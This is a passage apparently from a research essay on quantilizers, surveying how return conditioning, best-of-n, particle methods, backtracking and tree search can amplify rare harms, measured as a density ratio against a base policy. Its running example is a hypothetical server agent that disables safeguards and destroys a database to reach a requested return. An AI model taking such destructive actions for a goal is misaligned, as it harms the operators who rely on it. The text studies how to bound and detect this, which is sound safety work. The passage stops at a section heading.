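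Other models produce actions aimed at a high return whatever return is requested. Yang and Zhang found this in methods that train the model directly to raise its estimated return. One of these, QT, had a gap of 28.1 on the same HalfCheetah recordings, close to the Decision Transformer's 29.2, but asking QT for a modest return gives no protection against aggressive optimization.

The full distribution of achieved returns is more informative than the average gap. If a share D(s) of the model's rollouts and a share P(s) of base rollouts end with return s, then M is at least D(s)/P(s), because that is the average density ratio over those rollouts. Suppose a user asks the server agent to pass 30 checks, but 5% of its rollouts pass all 40, compared with 0.01% of base rollouts. M is then at least 500. If the agent reaches a return that the base policy could never produce, M is infinite. Exceeding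 the highest recorded return, as Chen and colleagues' model could in the game Seaquest, is therefore a warning sign for a quantilizer, although they present it as a strength. It is not proof, since the base policy might eventually have reached that return too.

### The right return from the wrong trajectories

Achieved returns can show that M is large, but they can't show that it is small, because very different trajectories can have the same return. Suppose 1 in 1,000 base rollouts that pass 38 checks also destroys the database. A model that destroys the database whenever it is asked for a return of 38 can still achieve exactly that return.

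Limited memory can cause a failure of this kind. Suppose the base policy makes one backup per job, at step 3 in half of the jobs and at step 30 in the rest. If a model's input covers only the last 20 steps, and the current state at step 30 doesn't show whether a backup was made at step 3, the model backs up with probability one half at each point and makes no backup in a quarter of jobs. The base policy never does this, so M is infinite, but the achieved returns look perfect if backups don't affect the checks.

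The training loss can also make the model depart from the base policy. When actions are continuous, the Decision Transformer minimizes squared error, so it learns to predict average actions that the base policy may never choose, as happened with Carey's Hopper agent.

Improving accuracy can even loosen the bound. Doctor gets closer to the requested return by choosing among N candidate actions at every step, and Pei and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they raised N from 2 to 300. But selecting at every step multiplies the ratios, so over 50 steps the limit on M is N^50 times the limit for the model that proposes the candidates.

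A developer who knows the base policy's action probabilities can test the distribution more directly. At each step, they divide the probability of the agent's action under the conditioned model by its probability under the base policy, and keep a running product of these ratios. For an exact model, the product equals P(r | h)/P(r), so it never exceeds 1/P(r). For the request with a base probability of 0.5%, any product above 200 means the model is wrong, even if the agent is on course for the requested return.

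The agent can also enforce this limit by checking the product before each action and handing the job to an engineer if the next action would raise the product above 200. No sequence of actions that the agent carries out can then be more than 200 times as likely as under the base policy, however badly the model has learned. Frequent handovers would show that the model matches the exact distribution poorly, and would leave the engineers with more jobs to finish.

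## When the environment is random

The density ratios for return-conditioned models hold only if the servers always respond the same way. In practice, a download sometimes times out, or another program locks a file at the wrong moment, so a model trained on high-scoring rollouts imitates the lucky ones as well as the skillful ones.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show the effect with a choice between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1 − ε. The second gives a reward of 1 with probability ε and otherwise nothing. The base policy takes each action half the time. Every episode with a return of 1 used the second action, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses it. With ε = 0.1, its average return is 0.1, while the first action would have given 0.9. More data doesn't help, because the model has already correctly learned which action precedes a return of 1, and that action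 has the lower expected return.

A more modest request often does help. For example, a model asked for 0.9 always takes the safe action. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a larger example with 100 slot-machine arms. One arm reliably pays about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. If a pull counts as a success when it pays more than 0.8, the reliable arm succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 30%. If the threshold is 0.99, the reliable arm succeeds 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile arm 6%, so a model that imitates successes favors the volatile arms.

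Chance outcomes can also mislead language-model agents through the notes they write. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, had models write a lesson after a scripted run in which the more reliable of two tools failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run and could see both tools' recorded reliability. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Lessons from a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no measurable effect.

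### How close to deterministic the world must be

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far a return-conditioned model can fall short of the return it is asked for:

average requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

H is the horizon, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The bound assumes that a fixed rule predicts the reward and next state from the current state and action. The largest probability that a step departs from this rule is ε. The bound also assumes that the base policy achieves the target return with probability at least α from every starting state, that the target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, and that the model has learned perfectly. The starting state may be random.

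Because of the factor H², the bound is small on long tasks only if departures from the rule are very rare. Suppose a task has 50 steps, 10% of base rollouts achieve the requested return, and 1 step in 1,000 departs from the rule. The bound is 0.001 × 12 × 2,500 = 30 points, out of a possible 50. To guarantee a shortfall of at most one point, departures would have to be rarer than 1 in 30,000 steps. In general, the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. In the two-action example, the bound is 2.2 and the actual shortfall is 0.9.

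Sometimes no requested reward makes the model reliably choose the best action. In another example from the same paper, the better action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, but the base policy takes it only 10% of the time. The other action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. Under the base policy, both actions produce a reward of 1 equally often, so a model asked for a reward of 1 takes each action half the time and averages 0.5 instead of 0.9.

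The base policy averages only 0.18, and the model raises this to 0.5 by making the better action five times as likely. A policy allowed to multiply probabilities by up to 1/0.18, or about 5.6, could average at most 0.54, so for a quantilizer this result is less of a failure than it seems.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, prove that models repeatedly retrained on their own rollouts behave almost optimally when the environment is close enough to deterministic. They also give an example of a random environment in which a tiny change in the transition probabilities appears to make the success rate jump.

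### How luck breaks the cap on the density ratio

Randomness in the environment also weakens the guarantee on hidden costs. Let g be the outcome the model is asked for, such as a particular return or a place in the top fraction. In a deterministic environment, an exact model's per-step ratios P(g | h, a)/P(g | h), multiplied together, cancel to leave at most 1/P(g).

In a random world, the environment's response can change the chance of g. If h′ is the history after the response, a factor of

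P(g | h, a) / P(g | h′)

remains for each response. A lucky response makes g more likely and the factor smaller than 1, while a setback makes the factor larger than 1. The two don't balance. P(g | h, a) is the average of P(g | h′) over the possible responses, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average. The factor therefore averages at least 1, and it averages exactly 1 only if no response changes the chance of g. A run of setbacks can multiply many large factors together, so M can again grow exponentially with the horizon.

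Suppose the server agent must install an update, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. After a failed attempt, the base policy gives up 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it disables one of three safeguards and tries again. Disabling all three destroys the database. The base policy installs the update in 53% of its jobs and destroys the database in (0.5 × 0.1)³ of them, or 1 in 8,000. In a deterministic world, a model asked for a successful installation would have an M of at most 1/0.53, or about 1.9.

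Giving up never leads to success, so this model disables a safeguard after every failed attempt. It destroys the database whenever the first three attempts fail, which happens in 1 of 8 jobs. M is 1,000 here and would be 10^k with k safeguards, while 1/P(g) would stay near 1.9.

Inspecting the training data would give little warning. Only about 1 in 8,400 of the successful base rollouts destroys the database, because the first attempt worked in 95% of them. Russo notes that a policy that imitates successes cannot reproduce the luck behind them.

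Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment, and concludes that it can't cause a dangerous shift in behavior. But the theorem covers only the success the developer measures. In the update example, conditioning raises the success rate from 53% to 94% but also raises the rate of destroyed databases a thousandfold.

Repeating success conditioning makes the selection stronger. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that for a broad class of random environments, this repetition converges to the best policy that uses only actions the base policy sometimes takes. That limiting policy is a maximizer, and its M may be very large.

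The running check on the density ratio still works, because the environment's probabilities are the same for the agent and the base policy. If the agent hands the job to an engineer before any action that would raise the product of its action ratios above 100, it can disable two safeguards but never the third. The engineer receives 1 job in 8, and the agent destroys no databases.

### Choosing among policies instead of runs

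Best-of-n keeps its cap of n if the winning sandbox becomes the real system. If the agent instead replays the winning actions in the real world, the cap can fail, because the world may respond differently than the sandbox did. For example, if each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of a different response, the agent leaves the simulated course in 64% of jobs, and may then do things the base policy never would.

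One simple fix is to replay the actions only until the first unexpected response, then sample the remaining actions from the base policy. Each candidate's actions then follow the base policy's distribution given the actual history, so each of the n candidates would behave like an ordinary base rollout in the real world. Choosing among them therefore keeps M at or below n, but selection may stop helping after the first unexpected response.

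The original quantilizer ranks whole policies by their expected scores, so luck doesn't affect the ranking. In the project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Kolb considers such a ranking infeasible for methods that must break the distribution down into separate action choices. An agent that samples complete policies doesn't need to break the distribution down this way.

In the update example, a deterministic policy amounts to the number of safeguards the agent is willing to disable. The base policy's random choices give these probabilities:

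| Safeguards it will disable | Base probability | Success rate | Jobs that destroy the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 75% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 87.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 93.75% | 12.5% |

A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of these policies succeeds in 76% of jobs and destroys the database in 1 of 800. That destruction rate is ten times the base rate, the maximum the bound allows.

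For a larger task, the agent can sample policies by fixing random seeds. A seed determines all the random numbers the base policy uses, so the agent still reacts to each observation but makes no further random choices. The agent draws n seeds, runs each in m simulated worlds, and then performs the real task using the seed with the highest average score. This takes n × m rollouts.

The bound M ≤ n holds as long as the real world's randomness is independent of the simulations. The proof is the same as for single rollouts, and it doesn't depend on m or the simulator's accuracy. Extra runs only help the agent distinguish good policies from those that did well by chance.

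The table applies this to the two-action example with ε = 0.1.

| Candidates (n) | Runs per candidate (m) | Total rollouts | Chance of choosing the gamble | Average payoff | Limit on M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 40% | 0.58 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 99% | 0.10 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 5% | 0.86 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.90 | 10 |

With one run per candidate, a larger n makes the result worse because the candidates are more likely to include a gamble that happened to win. Using the same 100 rollouts to run each candidate repeatedly gives a near-perfect payoff and a tenth of the worst-case risk.

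Luck can account for much of the variation between agent runs. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) measured this by testing samples from a language-model agent against different schedules of random tool faults. With a fault probability of 25%, luck accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in reward before training and 44% to 53% after 100 training steps. Suppose luck makes up half the variance, stable differences between candidates make up the rest, and both are normally distributed. Choosing the best of ten candidates after ten runs each then achieves 83% of the gain from choosing the best of a hundred after one run each.

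Testing all candidates in the same simulated worlds makes the comparison fairer. *Luck Is Not Skill* pairs rollouts this way during training by giving every rollout in a group the same faults. But sharing faults can also give every rollout the same reward, which leaves nothing to compare.

When the base policy is a language model, a slightly different log message can change everything the model writes afterwards, even with the same seed. A seed's performance in one world may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in another. It may work better to have the base policy write n plans, test each plan in m worlds, and carry out the best one with fresh randomness. M is still at most n, and a plan is more likely than a seed to produce similar behavior when the world changes.

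### Conditioning on what the agent controls

A return-conditioned model can avoid the extra factors if the user asks for a goal that carries no information about luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that an exact model reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that a trajectory reached the goal doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's responses. A return usually doesn't meet this condition, because a high return is evidence that the responses were favorable.

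The ESPER method first trains one network to sort trajectories into clusters and another to predict the environment's next response from the history and the cluster. The first network's training penalizes clusters that help the prediction and rewards clusters that reveal the agent's actions. ESPER then computes the average return in each cluster and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on these averages instead of the actual returns.

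In the two-action example, the ideal clusters are the two actions. Every gamble gets the label 0.1, whether it won or lost, and a request for 0.9 produces the safe action.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a method that learns cautious value estimates. The three tasks were a gambling game, Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes leaves the rightmost column open, and a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048. The best possible average return in each task is 1.

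| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the paper's text, the Decision Transformer scores only 0.2 in Connect Four, but ESPER is well ahead whichever figure is used. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million frames didn't improve the Decision Transformer. The returns ESPER achieved were also much closer to the ones requested.

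Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER doesn't account for random rewards and that it merges very different behaviors if their average returns are equal. Their method describes each trajectory by a learned code z. Training requires z to carry no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action provide. A second network predicts the average return for each z. To act, the agent samples K codes, picks the one with the highest predicted return, and follows the policy for that code.

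Yang and colleagues prove that with exact learning, following the policy for z produces the same distribution of trajectories as the base data labeled z. This restores the bound on hidden costs because P(z | h, a) now equals P(z | h′), so every extra factor is 1 and M is at most 1/P(z) for a fixed code. Sampling K codes and picking one works like choosing among K base policies by their expected scores, so M is at most K, and the agent needs only one real rollout.

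The constraint doesn't make an extreme choice safe. In the update example, a code for "disable all three safeguards" has a base probability of 1 in 1,000, so requesting it still gives an M of 1,000. But the user can now see this in advance from the code's probability, whereas they couldn't see it from the 53% success rate.

In the experiments, the codes covered only the next 20 steps. On a 50-step job, the agent would have to choose a code at least three times, which raises the limit on M to K³, or to K^50 if it chose again at every step.

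Yang and colleagues first tested Dichotomy of Control on the example in which a return-conditioned model takes each of two actions half the time. With 1,000 samples, it came close to the best possible average. On FrozenLake, a grid world where the agent sometimes slips sideways, it did about as well as the Decision Transformer when the data came from a fairly good policy. When 70% of the actions in the data were random, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. It also outperformed the Decision Transformer on most of the simulated robots with added noise. Like the ESPER experiments, these measured average returns rather than rare harms.

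Later methods have mostly pursued higher returns. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) adds an opponent that tries to lower the agent's return, and introduces a method called CART. In one of the paper's games, a risky action yields 5 with probability 90% and 15 with probability 10% if the opponent plays well, while the alternatives always yield 8. An earlier method favors the risky action because it can yield 15, but CART labels that action with its average payoff of 6. CART had the highest average worst-case return across five small synthetic games.

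*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) instead estimates the best return the data supports from each state and uses that as the target. This guarantees good performance in random environments if the estimates are accurate.

Neither method restores the cap on M, because both choose a new target at each state or action. The agent therefore selects again at every step, and the ratios multiply. ESPER and Dichotomy of Control are better suited to a quantilizer because they can label a whole trajectory once.

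Their guarantee still depends on removing all information about luck, and training does this only approximately. If each setback still raises the density ratio by 10%, 50 setbacks raise it by a factor of 117. Paster and colleagues found that leftover information about luck also hurt performance. In the gambling game, agents did worse when their clusters helped a network predict the environment's responses. A developer can run the same prediction test before deployment, but the average prediction error may not reveal leftover information that matters only in rare situations.

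## Search guided by the base policy

Best-of-n finishes every rollout before comparing them, so it uses most of its computation on rollouts it discards. A value estimate predicts, partway through a trajectory, how well it will end. An agent can use this estimate to save much of the work, either by abandoning poor rollouts early or by steering away from them one action at a time. Stepwise selection doesn't have to loosen the guarantee, because with exact estimates of the right quantity it reproduces the trajectory-level quantilizer. Discarding the worse half of the actions at every step does loosen it, and allowed an M of 2^50 on a 50-step job.

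### The exact stepwise rule

Let V(h) be the chance that a base rollout beginning with history h ends in the top fraction q. After h, the agent takes action a with probability

base(a | h) × V(h, a) / V(h).

Search follows the same rule as a perfect imitator of the top-scoring trajectories, but it computes the rule from value estimates and needs no retrained model. In a deterministic world, the intermediate values cancel as they do for the imitator, so the density ratio after any history h is V(h)/q, which never exceeds 1/q.

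Suppose the score is the number of precautions the agent skips, out of thirteen, and the base policy skips each one half the time. The top half of trajectories are those with at least seven skips. An agent that picks from the top half of actions at each step skips all thirteen every time. An agent following the exact rule skips the first precaution only 61% of the time, because a rollout that starts with a skip has a 61% chance of reaching seven. After the seventh skip, V is 1 whatever the agent does next, so it follows the base policy from then on. It skips all thirteen in 2 of 8,192 episodes, as the trajectory-level quantilizer does.

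*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) states the rule for language models in a more general form. Each complete response has a non-negative weight, and V(h) is the average weight of the base model's completions of h. The stepwise rule samples each response in proportion to its base probability times its weight. Weights of 1 for the top fraction of responses and 0 for the rest give the quantilizer, while weights that grow exponentially with the return give KL-regularized optimization.

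### Learning a capped return

Developers rarely know V, so they train a network to estimate it. They usually run many base rollouts, label every partial history with the result of its rollout, and fit the network to the labels.

In *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Kolb proposes to learn a quantilizer with soft Q-learning, an established reinforcement-learning algorithm. It normally weights each trajectory by the exponential of its return, and it learns the log of the average weight that follows each action. Kolb would replace the return R with

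log σ((R − β)/α),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when R = β. Well below the threshold β, this expression rises steadily with the return. Above β it levels off at zero, so extra return earns the agent almost nothing. As α shrinks, the method approaches sampling from the base rollouts that reach β, which is quantilization. A hard cutoff would give all other rollouts a weight of zero, which can cause trouble for practical learning algorithms.

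The smooth version gives up little safety if the learning is exact. No trajectory has a weight above 1, and every trajectory that reaches β has a weight of at least one half, so M is at most twice that of the exact quantilizer. In the earlier example, where ordinary rollouts return 0.2 and the rare disasters return 1.0, exponential weighting destroyed the database in 23% of jobs, while the smooth cap with β = 0.2 does so in at most 0.02%.

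The cap applies to the total return, so the agent has to remember how much reward it has already received. Three more points of reward matter to an agent just below the cap but not to one far above it. Kolb proposes storing the running total in the state and giving it as the reward at the last step. The proposal is a project plan without experiments, and its learned values would be subject to the same errors as any other learned values.

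### How small errors multiply

Let V̂ be the network's estimate and Z(h) the average of V̂ over the base policy's possible next actions. The agent chooses actions in proportion to base(a | h) × V̂(h, a), so each step has a density ratio of V̂(h, a)/Z(h). Exact values satisfy V̂(h) = Z(h), and everything cancels. If the estimate for each history is instead up to 1 + ε times the average of the estimates that follow it, a factor of up to 1 + ε remains at every step. If the estimate at the start is correct, M can reach about

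(1 + ε)^H / q.

Over 50 steps, a mismatch of 1% raises the limit on M by a factor of 1.6, a mismatch of 5% by a factor of 11, and a mismatch of 20% by a factor of 9,100. For example, the network might give every history that ends in a risky shortcut a rating 20% too high. If shortcuts are rare, the agent takes each one about 20% more often than it should, and a trajectory with a shortcut at every step becomes 9,100 times too likely.

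Typical behavior changes much less. Rohatgi and colleagues analyze a base model that writes random strings of a, b and c, with the goal of avoiding c. The network slightly overrates strings that end in a. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance from the correct distribution grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it is large. With ε = 0.1 and H = 50 letters, only about 13% of the agent's probability is misplaced, but the all-a string is ten times too likely. A test on ordinary outputs could easily miss this error.

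Some errors do not raise M. In another example, each estimate arrives one step late, so it contains no information about the newest action. The agent then behaves exactly like the base policy, which is safe but does not raise the score.

Errors also do not multiply if the estimates are consistent, meaning that they are the exact values for some other set of weights. The agent then samples correctly, but for the wrong score. If the network's estimates are the true chances of ending in some other set of trajectories with base probability q, M is still 1/q. The quantilizer's guarantee does not depend on the quality of the score, so consistency matters more for safety than accuracy.

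The running check on the density ratio works here too. Instead of calling an engineer, the agent can follow the base policy for the rest of the episode once any available action would push the product above 1/q. Z(h) is hard to compute when there are too many actions to list. For large vocabularies, Rohatgi and colleagues draw 32 candidates from the base model and choose among them, so the agent can only approximate its density ratio.

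### Particle methods

Particle methods run several partial rollouts, or particles, at once and move computation from weak ones to promising ones. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that best fits a quantilizer. The "twist" is a learned value estimate for partial text.

The server agent might start with ten copies of the servers and use the base policy to extend the rollout in each. It then weights each particle by V̂ for the new history divided by V̂ for the old one, and draws ten particles from the current ten, with replacement and in proportion to weight. Some particles disappear and others continue as several copies. The agent repeats this cycle until the rollouts are complete. It uses the true score instead of an estimate for the last weighting, and then picks one rollout.

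The final weighting uses the true score, so errors in the twists do not change the distribution that the method approaches as the number of particles grows. Zhao and colleagues show that the method works for filling gaps in text, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment, and sampling undesirable outputs from a pretrained model. A developer could also use it to look for disasters that ordinary base rollouts rarely produce.

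With few particles and bad estimates, though, M can be enormous. Suppose the agent runs K particles and makes m selections, counting the final pick as one of them. Before any selection, the expected number of particles that match the beginning of a trajectory is K times its base probability. Each intermediate resampling can turn one particle into K copies, which multiplies that expected number by at most K. The chance that the final pick returns the trajectory is no larger than the expected number of matching particles. Hence

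M ≤ K^m.

With a single selection at the end, a trajectory can become at most n times as likely as under the base policy, which is the limit for best-of-n. With ten particles and a selection after every ten steps of a 50-step job, there are five selections, so the limit rises to 10^5, or 100,000.

The limit is not just an artifact of the proof. Suppose the database is lost only when the agent takes a shortcut in each of five ten-step stretches. The base policy takes the shortcut in 16% of stretches, independently, so it loses the database in 1 in 10,000 jobs. If the estimates always favor the shortcut, a single particle that takes it replaces all the others. At least one of ten particles takes it in 82% of stretches, so the agent destroys the database in 38% of jobs, compared with at most 0.1% under best-of-10.

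Limiting how often the agent may copy a particle greatly lowers the bound on M. If no particle can have more than c copies after a resampling, and the agent picks uniformly from the final set, M is at most c^(m−1) for any estimates and any number of particles. With c = 2 and four resamplings, the bound is 16 instead of 100,000.

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) use a rule with a similar effect in *Rollout Roulette*, weighting each particle by the exponential of its reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one particle has at most about 2.7 times the weight of another, so each resampling multiplies the density ratio by no more than that. They argue for sampling over search because the highest-scoring answer is very sensitive to errors in the reward model, while sampling relies on the reward only to a limited degree. On math problems, their method improved 4 to 16 times faster with added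 computation than deterministic search. With their method, a model with 1.5 billion parameters outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o using only four rollouts.

Overconfident early scores can still cause most particles to disappear. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, 2025) measures the diversity of the particles and flattens the resampling weights when it drops. It also judges each particle partly by its possible next steps. Together, these changes improved task reward by up to 50% over strong baselines. Flatter weights also produce fewer copies of any one particle, so flattening tends to lower M as well as improve performance.

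*Reject, Resample, Repeat* suggests that a method can perform better without being safer. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a particle method using 32 particles with best-of-32 on the MATH500 math problems, running each method 100 times per problem. The particle method was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. They then made the value estimates sharper or flatter. Sharper estimates often gave higher accuracy but a worse match to the correct distribution, probably because they remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also some right ones. A developer who tunes a particle method for accuracy may therefore move it further from the quantilizer.

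Golowich and colleagues also show that resampling introduces errors even when the values are exact. The standard method then needs more particles as the horizon grows, although a single particle that follows the exact stepwise rule makes no error. Their improved version accepts or rejects each extension separately, so the particles don't interfere with each other, and it samples exactly when the values are exact.

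### Backtracking

VGB, an algorithm by Rohatgi and colleagues, compensates for errors in the value estimates V̂ by letting the generator delete its latest action. It takes a random walk on the tree of partial histories. From history h, it adds action a with weight base(a | h) × V̂(h, a) or deletes the latest action with weight V̂(h).

To see why this works, let P(h) be the base probability of h, and multiply all the weights at h by P(h). A move down from h to a longer history h′ then has weight P(h′) × V̂(h′), and so does the move back up. Because these weights are equal for every link, in the long run the walk visits each history in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete trajectory τ has just one link, with weight P(τ) × V̂(τ). If V̂(τ) is the true result, 1 in the top fraction and 0 elsewhere, the walk visits the top-scoring trajectories in proportion to their base probabilities,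 which is exactly the quantilizer's distribution. This distribution doesn't depend on the estimates for partial histories, so errors in those estimates affect only how long the walk must run.

A walk of finite length only approximates this distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the remaining error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If this distance is δ, the agent's disaster rate is at most the quantilizer's rate plus δ. A δ of 0.01 could add disasters in 1% of jobs, a hundred times the base rate. VGB's error shrinks exponentially as the walk gets longer, so a δ of one in a million is feasible. The basic error bound that Golowich and colleagues prove for particle methods shrinks only with the square root of the number of particles, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many particles.

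The exponential rate requires every estimate to be within a constant factor of the truth. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when the estimates are accurate only on average, VGB rarely gives a typical good response far too little probability. This guarantee helps performance, but hidden costs depend on the opposite error, giving a bad response far too much probability.

Their experiments compare VGB with the stepwise rule using the same learned estimates:

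- On the random strings of a, b and c, VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution, and its advantage grew with the length of the string.
- In a task where mistakes became visible only one step later, it took less time than the stepwise rule to find a valid answer, except when the network had had little training.
- When a small language model wrote test cases for Python code, the error in the distribution of their lengths was about a quarter lower.
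- When the model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", VGB produced more coherent text. The usual method bans the letter at each step and can't undo a phrase that leaves no natural continuation.

To save time, the tested version returns the first complete response it reaches instead of running for the full length. Stopping early can bias the result, so the exact guarantee does not cover this version.

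How far the generator backs up also affects its accuracy. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on partial texts where it was about to make a mistake. The model completed 33% of them correctly with ordinary sampling, 37% after deleting the last token and 79% after deleting the last eight.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, correct the stepwise rule without deleting anything. They prove that if V̂(h) and Z(h) always agree to within a factor of 1 + ε, the stepwise rule is within a distance of 2Hε from the correct distribution. For a 50-step task, this bound says nothing unless ε is below 1%. Their remedy is to generate complete trajectories one after another and keep or replace the current one according to the Metropolis–Hastings rule. For a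 quantilizer, the rule is simple. Let R be the density ratio of a trajectory under the faulty stepwise method. If both trajectories are in the top fraction, the new one replaces the old one with probability

min(1, R(old)/R(new)).

A trajectory that bad estimates have made too likely therefore has a lower chance of replacing another. With small ε, the error again shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, and the correction still works when the agent chooses among a limited pool of sampled actions at each step. This method would be easier for the server agent to use than VGB, which has to restore an earlier snapshot of the servers whenever it deletes an action.

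### Tree search with a policy prior

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero use the base policy differently. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program simulates many possible continuations from the current position and keeps a tree of the results. At each point in the tree, it follows the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

This is the PUCT formula. Q(a) is the average value found so far for action a, P(a) is its probability under the base policy, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the base policy favors and shrinks as the search tries them. After the last simulation, the program picks an action according to how often it tried each one.

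Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that the shares of visits closely follow the solution of a familiar problem, which is to maximize the average value minus λ times a KL divergence from the base policy. The solution is

π(a) = λ × P(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α makes the probabilities sum to one. With A available actions, the strength of the penalty is λ = c√N/(A + N), which falls roughly as 1/√N. The more the program searches, the less the base policy matters.

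As an example, suppose an agent has two actions and c = 1. The base policy takes the first in 1% of cases, and the search values it at 0.6 and the other at 0.5. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Simulations | Penalty λ | Probability of the rare action | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.098 | 11% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 69% | 69 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 90% | 90 |

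An action that is rarer under the base policy would not be much safer. Once λ is smaller than the gap in value between the best action and the next best, the best action gets a probability of at least 1 − λ/gap, however rarely the base policy takes it. The density ratio for one step is then limited only by 1/P(a), and the ratios multiply over the steps of a job.

The base policy delays the discovery of rare actions. If the search initially values an untried action at 0.5 less than the current favorite, and c = 1, an action with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 is not tried until after about 25 million simulations. This protects an agent with a small compute budget, but the protection depends on an arbitrary starting value and disappears as computers get faster.

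The direction of the KL divergence is also wrong for limiting hidden costs. AlphaZero's penalty averages over the base policy's actions, so it mainly penalizes giving low probability to actions the base policy often takes. Raising an action's probability from 1 in 10,000 to one half adds only 0.69 nats to the penalty. The usual divergence, which averages over the agent's actions, would add 3.9 nats for the same change, but it doesn't cap M either.

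### KL-regularized search

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, keep the penalty fixed on purpose. They wanted programs that play well but still play like people. Their method, piKL, starts from a model that imitates human players and settles on the rule

π(a) ∝ P(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

As λ decreases, the program moves away from human play and toward maximizing value. If values span a range D, the density ratio for one decision is at most e^(D/λ), which is about 22,000 when D = 1 and λ = 0.1. Over H steps, the general limit is e^(HD/λ), which is e^500 for the server agent.

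The limit on M is far lower when the world is deterministic and Q(a) is the exact average return when the base policy takes over after action a. By Jensen's inequality, the density ratio of each step is then at most exp(advantage/λ), where the advantage is the action's value minus the average value of the base policy's actions. Over an episode, the advantages add up to the final return minus the return expected at the start, so M is at most e^(D/λ) for the whole episode, whatever its length.

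This argument fails for most search programs, because they usually estimate an action's value by assuming it will be followed by the best play they can find. Suppose a job succeeds only when the agent takes one unusual action at every step. Such a program values that action at 1 and all others at 0 at each of the 50 steps, and can multiply the action's probability by 22,000 each time.

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search with 50 simulations per move and varied c, where a higher c keeps play closer to the imitation model. They measured how often the program's first choice matched the human player's move. The chess models imitate players rated near 1100, 1500 and 1900, and the Go model imitates professionals. The table gives this accuracy in percent.

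| Model | Imitation alone | Search, best c | Search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

A little search made the programs much stronger and more human-like. With some settings, they won more than 90% of games against the imitation model and also predicted human moves better than it did. People plan ahead, which the imitation models don't do explicitly, so a program that departs from its imitation model can play more like a person. When the penalty for departing from the model was too weak, the programs became less human-like.

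piKL itself was tested on Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances, in a version where players could not send messages. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. In games among a mixed pool of programs, it took 32.9% of the points on average, compared with 31.3% for search without a penalty and 7.9% for the imitation model.

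These results suggest that an agent can gain a lot of performance while staying near human behavior. But they are averages over ordinary moves, so they give no information about rare disasters. In Diplomacy, the program also considered at most 30 likely actions per player, drawn from the imitation model, so some of its human likeness may come from this shortlist rather than the penalty.

*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) applies the same exponential rule after each search, with a λ that the developer sets. The agent samples from the resulting distribution during training, but during evaluation it always takes the most probable action. The evaluation rule removes the limit of e^(D/λ) on each decision, because an action with a base probability of 1 in a million can become certain.

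### Search in language-model agents

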